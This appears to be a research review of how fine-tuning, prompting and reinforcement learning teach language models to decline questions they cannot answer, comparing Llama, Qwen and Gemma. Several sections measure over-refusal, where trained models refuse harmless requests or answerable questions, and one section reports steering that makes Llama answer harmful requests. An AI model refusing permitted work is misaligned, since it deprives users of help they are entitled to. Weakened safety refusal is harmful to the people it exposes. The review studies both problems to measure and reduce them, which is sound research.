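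In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) show how much the choice can matter. They used reinforcement learning to train versions of Qwen3 1.7B on logic puzzles with different penalties for wrong answers. The version trained without a penalty scored 0.837 when wrong answers lost no points, but −2.36 when each lost 20 points. With that 20-point deduction, the version trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.559. No version scored best at every deduction, and the one trained with a penalty of 20 declined every puzzle.

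When the penalty for a wrong answer is unknown or likely to change, it is easier to adjust a threshold after training than to retrain with a different share of "I don't know" examples. The refusal token of Jain and colleagues allows this. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) leaves refusals out of training, because models trained to abstain can end up answering only a narrow range of questions. Its method instead withholds an answer when a separate confidence estimate falls below a threshold, which can be set directly from t if the estimate is well calibrated.

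## Why does the same data affect Llama, Qwen and Gemma models differently?

Nobody has established why the same training examples change some models much more than others. In the largest controlled comparison, they raised Gemma's score for admitting ignorance by about 25 percentage points and Llama's by about one. The developer's instruction training explains much of how often a released model declines to answer, but the gap was just as wide between base models, which had not had that training.

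Most refusal-aware methods are a poor test of whether the same data affects models differently, because each model's training targets depend on its own errors. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by asking about things that no model could know.

### Training on invented terms

The HypoTermInstruct dataset uses 676 invented terms. None of the terms turned up in searches of three search engines and Dolma, a very large collection of pre-training text. Each question combines an invented term with a real one. For example, one asks how bad publicity affects a company's reputation "in the midst of an information cascade flux". The model is trained to explain publicity and then say it has no information about the flux. Other questions contain only real terms and have ordinary target answers.

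Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel fine-tuned the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B with LoRA, using 100 randomly chosen training settings for each of the four models. They ran each setting twice, changing only the data, which gave 400 pairs of runs. The control run in each pair used 68,856 examples from seven general instruction datasets. The other run replaced 8,961 of these (13%) with examples from HypoTermInstruct.

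The main measure, the HypoTerm Score, counts a reply as good if it mentions both terms, admits that the invented one is unknown and doesn't deny that the real one exists. The test terms come from two topics that were not in the training data. The table gives the median change within pairs, in percentage points:

| Model | HypoTerm Score | Supported claims in biographies | MMLU | Instructions followed | Safety |
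|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −0.36 | −1.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | +0.54 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | +0.30 | −0.46 |

*HypoTermInstruct*, an earlier summary of the work, called the dataset architecture-agnostic. Anyone can use the dataset with any model, but the later paper describes its effect as highly dependent on the model's architecture.

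The habit barely carried over to biographies, where the share of supported claims rose by less than one point even for Gemma. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel give an example of transfer in which the control version of Llama wrote 49 claims about the singer Liam Payne, 10% of them supported, while the matching version wrote 12, 83% of them supported. But they took this example from the pair of runs with the largest difference in score, and the medians suggest that such cases are rare.

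The side effects were also small. The drop in MMLU scores was statistically significant only for the instruct version of Llama and the base version of Gemma. Safety scores fell significantly only for the base models, by about two points. The new examples teach a model to say when it doesn't know something and otherwise to be helpful, but none shows it refusing a harmful request. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel think training on these examples made the base models less cautious, while the instruct models kept more of their earlier safety training.

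They checked for over-refusal by looking at questions that contain only real terms. The last column gives the change in reply length on the whole HypoTerm test.

| Model | Reply ignores the terms | Reply says it doesn't know | Reply gives a real answer | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −1.99 | +0.10 | +1.55 | +1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | −1.65 | +0.19 | +1.36 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | −5.19 | +1.84 | +2.33 | +49.1% |
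| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | −3.01 | +1.41 | +0.87 | +42.4% |

(The first three columns are separate medians, so they don't add up to zero.)

Gemma responded "I don't know" to real terms slightly more often, but it also left them unaddressed less often, so it gave more actual answers overall. This trade-off is much better than most refusal-aware tuning achieves, probably because an invented term is easier for a model to detect than a gap in its knowledge of real things.

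Gemma's replies grew almost 50% longer on this test, while their length on the other tests changed by at most 6%. Part of Gemma's gain may come from this extra length, since a reply must mention both terms to count as good and a longer one is more likely to do so. But length is unlikely to be the main reason, because on questions about real terms, the share of replies that ignored those terms fell by only three to five points.

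### The explanation from inside the models

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel looked for the cause in the LoRA matrices. For each part of the network, they compared the control run with the matching run by the main direction in which training had changed the weights. In Gemma, the new data changed this direction only slightly in the attention query, key and value matrices, but greatly in the attention output matrix. In Llama, the directions differed almost everywhere, with cosine similarities below 0.4.

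They conclude that Gemma learned something like a veto at a single point in the network, while what Llama learned was spread thinly across the whole network. Because LoRA matrices have limited capacity, this would weaken the effect in Llama and displace some of its ability to follow instructions.

Limited LoRA capacity seems unlikely to explain the difference, since Kaplan and colleagues' smaller Qwen model learned thousands of new facts with LoRA, and a single habit of replying should need less capacity. If capacity were the limit, Llama's gain should also grow with rank. The runs used ranks from 4 to 64, but the paper gives only medians over all ranks, so its published results can't test this.

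A simpler possibility is that many of the learning rates were too low for Llama. They ranged from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ on a logarithmic scale, so about half the runs used less than 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is low for LoRA. If most of the Llama runs hardly changed the model, the median gain would be close to zero even if the well-tuned runs gained a lot. Llama may therefore be able to learn this habit, but under a narrower range of settings than Gemma.

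### How often untrained models decline

Released models differ widely before anyone fine-tunes them. Kazei (2026) asked small instruct models 800 PopQA questions in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. Llama's split between correct and wrong answers is calculated from his published counts.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.8% | 24.4% | 62.9% |
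| Qwen3 4B | 14.8% | 83.6% | 1.6% |

Llama and Qwen gave about the same number of correct answers, but Qwen gave more than three times as many wrong ones. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters graded all the replies. Nobody has checked its grading of Llama by hand, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly about events after its training data ended, Llama declined 97.5%, Gemma 2 2B 55% and Qwen3 1.7B 37%. Less factual knowledge doesn't explain Llama's higher rate. On a second set of questions, about events and works from before the models' training data ended, Llama answered 81% correctly, compared with 70% for Gemma and 47% for Qwen.

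The ranking changes with the kind of question, however. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, asked models about more than 60,000 invented terms, events and works. Any informative reply counts as a hallucination. The table averages their results over two subsets and four ways of asking:

| Model | Questions about invented things answered |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 21% |
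| Qwen3 4B | 13% |
| Qwen3 14B | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71% |

Qwen3 4B answered 98% of the PopQA questions but only 13% of the questions about invented names. It usually declines when a name is invented and guesses when the name is real but obscure. A model's refusal rate on one kind of question therefore does not reliably predict how it will behave on another.

### The gap between answering and abstaining

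Another way to compare models is to look at their scores just before they begin a reply. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, did this for ten instruct models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They collected 17 tokens that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately" and "Cannot", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. The gap for a question x is

Δ(x) = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

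The gap Δ is a difference between scores before softmax, so the best answering token is e^Δ times as likely as the best abstaining one. A gap of 2 makes it about 7 times as likely, and a gap of 11 about 60,000 times. When the gap is negative, the model tends to abstain. The sign of the gap matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

Half of the questions had no answer, either because nobody knows it or because the passage didn't contain it. The table gives the average gap when a model made each kind of mistake, and how often it leaned towards answering an unanswerable question:

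| Model | Average gap, wrongly answering | Average gap, wrongly declining | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +11.75 | −8.96 | 41.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +10.85 | −7.94 | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | +2.08 | −1.36 | 34.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +1.48 | −2.06 | 10.7% |
| Phi-4-mini 4B | +2.38 | −1.36 | 32.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | +3.23 | −3.39 | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +2.86 | −1.89 | 31.5% |
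| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.55 | −3.82 | 20.8% |

Gemma's gap is several times as large as the others' both when it wrongly answers and when it wrongly declines. Its scores seem more spread out in general, so the large gap doesn't simply reflect a stronger tendency to answer. In the last column, Gemma 3 4B is only seven points above the Qwen model of the same size.

A large gap should make a model harder to retrain. For an "I don't know" target, the gradient on the first token's score is close to −1 whether the gap is 3 or 11, so each step pushes the score up about equally hard, but with the larger gap it has much further to rise. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar when they tripled the output of the model parts that favour abstaining. This reduced the share of held-out unanswerable questions that Qwen3.5 4B wrongly answered from 38% to 15%, but Gemma 3 4B's share fell only from 43% to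 41%.

Yet HypoTermInstruct changed Gemma the most. The two results are compatible. The target answers in HypoTermInstruct explain the real term first and express ignorance only later, so the gap at the first token has little effect on a refusal that comes in the third paragraph.

### Testing the explanations

Models differ in how often they decline to answer before fine-tuning, and one that rarely declines has more room to change. Gemma 3 4B had plenty of room, since it answered 90% of Jung and Gonen's questions about invented medical terms. In Meta's ConfQA experiment, Gemma 3 4B declined 4.5% of the DBpedia questions before training and Qwen2.5 7B declined 26%. After training, with the instruction to answer only if confident, they declined 92% and 89%. Gemma changed more because it started with a lower refusal rate and both models ended with similar ones.

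This doesn't explain Llama's tiny gain from HypoTermInstruct. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel tested 15 models without this training, and the best, Llama 3.1 405B, had a HypoTerm Score of only 20.7%. A model that declines to define an invented term can still treat the term as real when it appears in the background of another question, so the 8-billion-parameter Llama probably had plenty of room to improve too.

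Differences in what the models know cannot directly explain the result, because no model knows the invented terms. Knowledge matters more in ordinary refusal-aware tuning, where a model that knows less is trained on more refusals. Even there, it doesn't fully explain the differences between models. In Asaria and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B had similar hallucination rates before and after confidence-based training, but the tuned Llama answered 28% of the questions and the tuned Qwen 19%.

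**Size.** Among Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones answered fewer questions about invented things, but the 32-billion-parameter model answered 18%, almost as many as the smallest. On PopQA, Qwen3 1.7B and 4B both declined about 2% of questions. These differences are small compared with the difference between Llama and Gemma 3. Size could still matter for HypoTermInstruct, where the Llama model had twice as many parameters as the Gemma model. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 12B would help settle this.

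Meta's instruction training doesn't seem to explain why Llama gained so little from fine-tuning. If that training had left Llama with little to learn, the base model, which never had it, should have gained more than the instruct model. But the base model gained 0.19 points and the instruct model gained 1.15, while both Gemma models gained about 25.

The developer's earlier training is the best explanation for how often released models decline to answer. Kazei points out that Meta used a form of refusal-aware tuning on Llama 3, training it to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. *HALoGEN* (2025) suggests post-training as a possible reason for the high refusal rates of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

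The family name "Llama" or "Gemma" is a poor guide to a model's willingness to decline questions, which can change more between two releases in a family than between two companies' models. In Bang and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 70B declined 52% of the questions, while Llama 3.3 70B, a later release of the same size, declined 20%. Gemma 2 9B answered 15% of the questions about invented things, and Gemma 3 12B answered 71%. Gemma 3 4B answered 90% of the questions about invented medical terms, while MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, answered 47%.

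### Whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones

Models might also differ in how well their internal states predict whether an answer will be right. Kazei trained probes to make this prediction for PopQA questions that the model had answered. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the probe was correct 82% of the time for Llama 3.2 3B and 79% for Qwen3 1.7B, so the two models' internal states contain about equally useful information for refusal training.

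The Llama and Qwen probes draw on different information. Simple features of the question, such as its words, predicted Qwen's errors 76% of the time and Llama's 62%, so Qwen's probe may have learned mainly which kinds of question Qwen gets wrong. When Kazei applied the probes to other question sets without retraining them, Llama's probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while Qwen's did slightly worse than that guess.

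This suggests that refusal training should carry over to new kinds of question better in Llama than in Qwen. But in the closest experiment, Gao and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B lost almost all its correct answers on multiple-choice science questions after R-Tuning on Natural Questions, while Qwen2.5 7B kept more than half. That experiment used larger models and also changed the answer format, so it doesn't refute Kazei's finding, but it is a reason not to rely on that finding.

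### What holds across families

The main effects mostly go in the same direction across model families. Training on "I don't know" targets reduced false answers in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, training on new facts caused forgetting in both Qwen and Llama, and Recall Rewrite made both Qwen3 and OLMo 3 decline more often. Training on explicit refusals also seems to work across models that read images. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), SFT raised refusal rates to at least 84% in all three models tested, whereas direct preference optimisation produced rates from 31% to 89%.

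The same method can affect different models by different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions. For example, UNIT-cut improved Llama's biographies far more than Qwen's, and the NOVA filter helped two Qwen models but hurt Llama.

Very few of these comparisons vary only the model family. The models usually also differ in size, pre-training data and later training, and many experiments include only one training run per model. Asaria and colleagues come closest to matching sizes, but they ran each method only once per model. HypoTermInstruct uses 100 pairs per model, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it includes only one size each of Llama and Gemma, so any difference between those two models could be the cause. Kazei proposes changing the developer's later training while keeping the family fixed, which would separate two of the explanations that current experiments do not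 distinguish.

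## What else changes in a model trained this way?

Fine-tuning on factual questions can also change how a model handles harmful requests, how well its uncertainty predicts its mistakes, and how well it does unrelated tasks such as mathematics. These side effects were small in the HypoTermInstruct experiment, but in other experiments they were larger than the change in factual accuracy.

### Harmful requests

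Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* that making a model more truthful weakens its refusal of harmful requests. Their clearest evidence comes from steering a model while it answers, not from fine-tuning it to be truthful. They first trained a very small LoRA to make Llama 3 8B Instruct give wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This gave them a direction inside the model that leads towards false answers, and they steered the model in the opposite direction.

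| Strength of the push | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The push probably did some general damage to the model, since several of the published harmful replies begin with garbled words such as "I'm'd be happy". The rise in accuracy means it did not simply break the model, though. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report any equally strong pushes in random directions, which would show how much of the lost refusal comes from this damage.

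They trace the effect to attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. They switched off one head at a time and measured how far the log-probabilities of a wrong and a right answer fell:

influence = (fall for the wrong answer) − (fall for the right answer)

A head with a positive influence supports false answers. Applying the same method to refusals and harmful replies identifies the heads that support refusal. The two groups overlapped, and suppressing 20 of the shared heads led to more unsafe replies. This confirms that these heads matter for refusal, but suppressing refusal heads outside the overlap might have had the same effect. The overlap may also be overstated, because the researchers looked for refusal heads using 157 requests that steering had already stopped the model from refusing.

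Their fine-tuning runs used harmless multiple-choice questions about common sense. TruthfulQA is in its multiple-choice form here, so its scores differ from those above.

| Model | Training | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, StrongReject | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.8% | 0.3% | 34.8% |
| | All weights | 9.2% | 9.9% | 34.6% |
| | LoRA | 2.9% | 1.0% | 33.2% |
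| | With the remedy | 0.6% | 0.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 0.2% | 1.3% | 47.3% |
| | All weights | 0.2% | 3.5% | 47.5% |
| | LoRA | 0.6% | 3.2% | 43.8% |
| | With the remedy | 0.0% | 1.6% | 49.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning weakened Llama's refusals, which shows that even harmless training data can have this effect. It did not make Llama more truthful, so these runs don't show a tradeoff between truthfulness and refusal.

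The remedy protects refusal during training. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, first picks out the features in the shared heads that go with refusal. Each training step then leaves out the part of the update that would change them:

g⊥ = g − Π(g)

where g is the gradient and Π(g) is its projection onto the refusal features. A harder test supports the choice of features. With harmful examples mixed into the training data, Llama gave unsafe replies to 55.2% of AdvBench requests after LoRA training and to 4.0% with the remedy. Protecting random features instead left the figure at 40.0%. On seven other tasks, the remedy cost Llama about one point of average accuracy compared with LoRA.

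### Learning to refuse in two stages

Refusal-aware tuning can have the opposite effect, because it teaches the model to decline. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues trained three instruct models with two methods: CRaFT, which teaches a model to decline questions it cannot answer, and FalseReject, which teaches it to refuse unsafe requests but not harmless ones that look similar. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the last column covers harmless requests from a test called XSTest.

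| Model | Training | TriviaQA correct | MMLU | GSM8K | AdvBench refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 63.1% | 62.9% | 65.5% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| | Knowledge only | 51.6% | 65.5% | 42.3% | 31.4% | 59.6% |
| | Knowledge, then safety | 57.5% | 61.8% | 66.6% | 69.4% | 15.2% |
| | Safety, then knowledge | 42.2% | 46.6% | 35.3% | 95.4% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 45.3% | 69.0% | 62.6% | 12.3% | 35.3% |
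| | Knowledge only | 43.8% | 70.8% | 37.5% | 24.4% | 54.8% |
| | Knowledge, then safety | 44.8% | 70.5% | 70.1% | 64.4% | 18.2% |
| | Safety, then knowledge | 41.1% | 61.5% | 60.2% | 94.8% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 68.2% | 71.2% | 47.6% | 57.1% | 82.8% |
| | Knowledge only | 53.3% | 65.2% | 45.2% | 70.0% | 68.6% |
| | Knowledge, then safety | 67.5% | 69.6% | 51.8% | 72.7% | 32.4% |
| | Safety, then knowledge | 43.6% | 60.3% | 45.3% | 91.5% | 84.2% |

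Training for knowledge first preserved most of each model's general ability. The reverse order lowered MMLU scores by 8 to 16 points, and Llama also lost 30 points in mathematics. In all three models, mixing both datasets in a single run gave fewer correct TriviaQA answers than training on them one after the other in either order.

Son and colleagues suggest that safety training, when it comes first, suppresses responses too broadly. Another possible explanation is that the last stage affects the model most. CRaFT normally trains on far more refusals than real answers, so a model that finishes with it has most recently been trained mainly to decline, whereas FalseReject also trains the model to answer.

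Knowledge training alone cut Llama's and Qwen's mathematics scores by 23 and 25 points, while their MMLU scores rose slightly. Later safety training raised the mathematics scores above their starting level, so the models had probably not lost the ability to calculate. They may have learned to answer too briefly or to decline.

Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four matched questions to see why one kind of refusal affects the other. In each set, one question concerns something fictional or unverifiable, one is unsafe, and the other two are close variants that the model should answer. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the model's internal state on the answerable variant from its state on the matching refused question, then averaged the differences over the sets to get a direction. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and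 0.79.

A probe trained to tell unsafe requests from safe ones also told unanswerable questions from answerable ones 80–86% of the time. But a probe trained on answerable and unanswerable questions told unsafe requests from safe ones only 58–63% of the time, where 50% is chance.

Declining to answer a factual question and refusing a harmful request have so much in common that training one can easily shift the other. Refusal of harmful requests may then get weaker or stronger depending on whether the factual training mainly rewards answering or declining.

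### Wrong answers become easier to detect

A model that answers every question can still be useful if users can tell from its uncertainty which answers to discard. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B for one epoch on about 2,500 questions with their reference answers. They used LoRA and two closely related methods, DoRA and PiSSA. Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 6.1 points on TriviaQA, by 0.4 to 3.1 on Natural Questions, and by at most 1.6 on SQuAD, where a passage contains the answer.

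Errors became considerably easier to detect by some measures after LoRA training. The table shows how often, before and after training, a random wrong answer looked more uncertain than a random correct one (chance is 50%).

| Model | Test | Probability of the whole answer | Average uncertainty per token | Probe of the internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Natural Questions | 69.8% → 76.2% | 73.0% → 72.3% | 75.3% → 72.2% |
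| | TriviaQA | 81.5% → 86.6% | 84.6% → 83.0% | 80.9% → 86.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Natural Questions | 71.9% → 78.2% | 72.3% → 68.0% | 76.0% → 72.7% |
| | TriviaQA | 81.3% → 89.7% | 83.2% → 81.5% | 85.6% → 86.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 67.9% → 78.9% | 66.8% → 70.6% | 77.5% → 72.8% |
| | TriviaQA | 75.7% → 86.9% | 74.0% → 78.2% | 86.7% → 86.8% |

Measures that compare ten sampled answers for agreement also improved. Full fine-tuning produced the same pattern, so it isn't peculiar to LoRA.

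The probe results suggest that the models did not get better at representing whether their answers were right. On Natural Questions, the probe performed worse after training for every model and training method. Hu and colleagues link the gains to more uniform answers. Before fine-tuning, a model may answer in two words or in two sentences, and this variation in form adds noise to any measure based on probability or agreement.

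One test of this explanation put examples of short answers in untrained Llama's prompt. On SQuAD, answer lengths became more uniform and detection improved, without any training. Neither happened on Natural Questions or TriviaQA. These results fit the explanation, but they cover only three comparisons with one model. A stronger check would use a prompt that also produces answers of uniform length on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

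Training also removed nearly all refusals. Llama declined to answer 106 of 1,805 Natural Questions items before LoRA training and three after it. Hu and colleagues left refusals out of the scores, so the trained models were scored on some questions that the untrained ones had skipped. If the trained models got those questions wrong and were obviously uncertain about them, that made detection look better. But this can't explain the whole gain, because Mistral declined just one TriviaQA question before training and its detection score still improved by 11 points.

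These results help explain why, in the earlier Qwen2.5 7B experiment with passages, a confidence threshold worked well on a model that never declined to answer on its own. But a threshold still misses many errors. Before training, 34.7% of Llama's wrong answers on Natural Questions were in the more confident half of its answers, and training lowered that share by at most about five percentage points.

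### The learning rate

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can prevent much of the damage fine-tuning does to a model's other abilities. They fine-tuned all the weights of three small models on about 10,000 medical calculations, such as working out a risk score from a patient's notes. They measured these other abilities by the average score on tests of following instructions, mathematics and programming.

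| Model | Medical score, rate 10⁻⁶ | Medical score, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General ability, rate 10⁻⁶ | General ability, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.5% | 54.6% | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.8% | 57.8% | 78.4% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.9% | 55.1% | 67.3% | 26.6% |

On average, the higher learning rate raised the medical task score by 2.4 points and lowered general ability by 31 points. Models trained with LoRA hardly learned the task at either rate, so the experiment gives little guidance for LoRA, which people usually train at much higher rates. Hu and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁵, and Mahmoud and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁴.

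Lin, Wang and colleagues did not test this conclusion on factual recall. Their medical task required calculation, and their other task was to classify products in an online shop. The general test they list that comes closest to factual recall is MMLU, where the model only has to choose among given answers.

Their theory gives a reason for doubt about facts. For a required improvement Δ on the new task and a step size λ, it limits the loss of general ability to

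loss ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term. Kaplan and colleagues' account of interference points the same way. Halving the step size roughly doubles the number of steps needed to learn a new fact, so the total push on similar old facts stays about the same. A low rate may therefore protect old facts mainly by leaving the new ones unlearned. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

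A low learning rate also doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its other abilities. Son and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁶, near the lower of the two rates, and still saw the large drops in mathematics after knowledge training. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 points in general ability after SFT. In one of its examples, a model's mathematics score rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model no longer followed instructions about the format of its answers.

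When a higher learning rate is necessary, Lin, Wang and colleagues suggest weighting each target token by p^(1/τ), where p is its current probability and τ is adjusted during training. With τ at 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.9 keeps 81% of its weight, and one with a probability of 0.1 keeps 1%. At the higher rate, the weighting raised average general ability from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered the medical score from 55.8% to 54.2%. In factual training, the unlikely tokens are often the unfamiliar facts, so the method might reduce the harm from incidental new facts but would be a poor choice for teaching them.

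### What an evaluation must include

A test of factual accuracy misses most of these changes. To detect them, an evaluation needs:

- **Harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.** Judged by AdvBench alone, safety training followed by knowledge training looks like the best option in all three models.
- **The same grader before and after training.** Mahmoud and colleagues found unsafe replies to under 1% of AdvBench requests from untrained Llama 3 8B, while Son and colleagues found that it refused only 21% of them. A safe reply need not be a refusal, but results this far apart are not comparable between studies.
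- **Tasks that need worked answers or a set format.** Multiple-choice scores can hold steady while a model gets much worse at mathematics.
- **Closed-book questions that the model answered correctly before training, including some on unrelated topics.** A small rise in overall accuracy can hide many forgotten facts if the model has gained slightly more than it lost.
- **The number of wrong answers that pass a confidence threshold, with refusals counted separately.** The threshold has to be set again after training, because fine-tuning shifts the confidence scores.
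- **A control run on other data of the same size.** Harmless questions about common sense were enough to weaken Llama's refusals, so a change after factual training need not come from the facts.

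## Do prompts or reinforcement learning do better than fine-tuning on examples?

In the most direct comparisons, reinforcement learning that ranks a refusal above a wrong answer produced more correct answers per wrong answer than refusal-aware tuning did. Prompting a model to abstain, without further training, takes almost no effort. It works well when the passages given to the model lack the answer, but badly when one of them contains a false answer.

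### Instructions to abstain

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* tested three instruct models without further training, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on the same questions with different passages. In the "missing" condition, the model receives five distractor passages. In the "misleading" condition, it receives four distractors and a real passage in which a plausible wrong answer replaces the correct one. For example, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn names Anne Archer instead. The model should decline to answer in both conditions.

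The table gives the share of questions answered, averaged over the three models and two question sets:

| Instruction or check | Missing | Misleading | Only supporting passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passages | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Also abstain if they are insufficient | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Also reason about this first | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Compare with the model's closed-book answer | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
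| Check the passages against the closed-book answer | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

An explicit instruction nearly stopped the models from answering when evidence was missing. The required reply format helped by making every model choose between "answer" and "abstain", so an ordinary chat prompt may work less well.

The instruction also made the models refuse 378 questions that they had otherwise answered when given supporting passages, 46% of them correctly. About 57% of all their answers in that setting were correct, so the extra refusals were only slightly better targeted than random ones.

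With a misleading passage, 63% of the answers given under the explicit instruction repeated the planted error and 3% were correct. The instruction is to check whether the passages contain enough information to answer, and a misleading passage does, even though the answer it supports is wrong. Asking the model to reason first doesn't change what it is told to check.

The last two methods use the model's memory as a second source, but the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly without passages. The checks therefore rejected many good answers, and the second check also failed when the model's memory contained the same error as the passage.

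This experiment included no fine-tuned models, so it cannot show whether prompting does better than SFT. The comparisons below test both methods on the same model, so they can be used to answer that question.

### What a reward can express

The SFT loss does not distinguish between outputs that differ from the target. If the target is "Punta Gorda" and the model gives it a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.3 whether the other 90% goes to "Belmopan" or to "I don't know". Adding refusals as targets changes which questions the model declines, but the loss still has no specific penalty for a wrong answer.

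Reinforcement learning can rank them through the reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. They use GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each question and compares each reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a group contains one correct answer, one refusal and two wrong answers. The mean reward is −0.25, and the advantages are about 1.5 for the correct answer, 0.3 for the refusal and −0.9 for each wrong answer, so training makes the refusal slightly more likely. If the group had two correct answers and one wrong one besides the refusal, the mean would be positive and training would make the refusal less likely.

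In general, under this reward, refusing scores higher than answering when fewer than 50% of answers would be correct, as on a test that deducts one point per error. A two-way reward gives −1 to both refusals and errors, so refusing never scores higher than guessing.

The reward for a refusal affects how readily a model refuses. Given retrieved passages, Llama 3.1 8B declined 15.4% of questions from CRAG when the reward for a refusal was −0.5, 24.0% when it was 0 and 33.7% when it was +0.5. Wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%, and correct answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% and then 50.5%.

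The rewards are also based on the model's current answers, so they don't go out of date as refusal-aware labels can. When Wei and colleagues labeled unknown questions before training, the results got slightly worse.

### The same models trained six ways

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. In every prompt, they told the model to reason step by step and to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The table gives the average percentages of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

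| Training (correct / wrong / declined) | Llama, no passages | Llama, with passages | Qwen, no passages | Qwen, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 |
| Plain SFT | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0 | 41.1 / 58.9 / 0 | 21.3 / 78.7 / 0 | 40.9 / 59.1 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 40.1 / 48.8 / 11.1 | 9.8 / 11.3 / 78.9 | 37.7 / 35.6 / 26.7 |
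| SFT on the model's own reasoning | 31.7 / 56.8 / 11.5 | 37.7 / 53.5 / 8.8 | 23.8 / 48.4 / 27.8 | 41.1 / 30.2 / 28.7 |
| Two-way reward | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

The clearest comparison is Llama without passages, because R-Tuning and the three-way reward made it decline about equally often. Its share of correct answers was 11 percentage points higher with the reward than with R-Tuning, and its share of wrong answers was 13 points lower. Its hallucination rate was 63% with R-Tuning, about the same as the untrained model's, and 40% with the reward.

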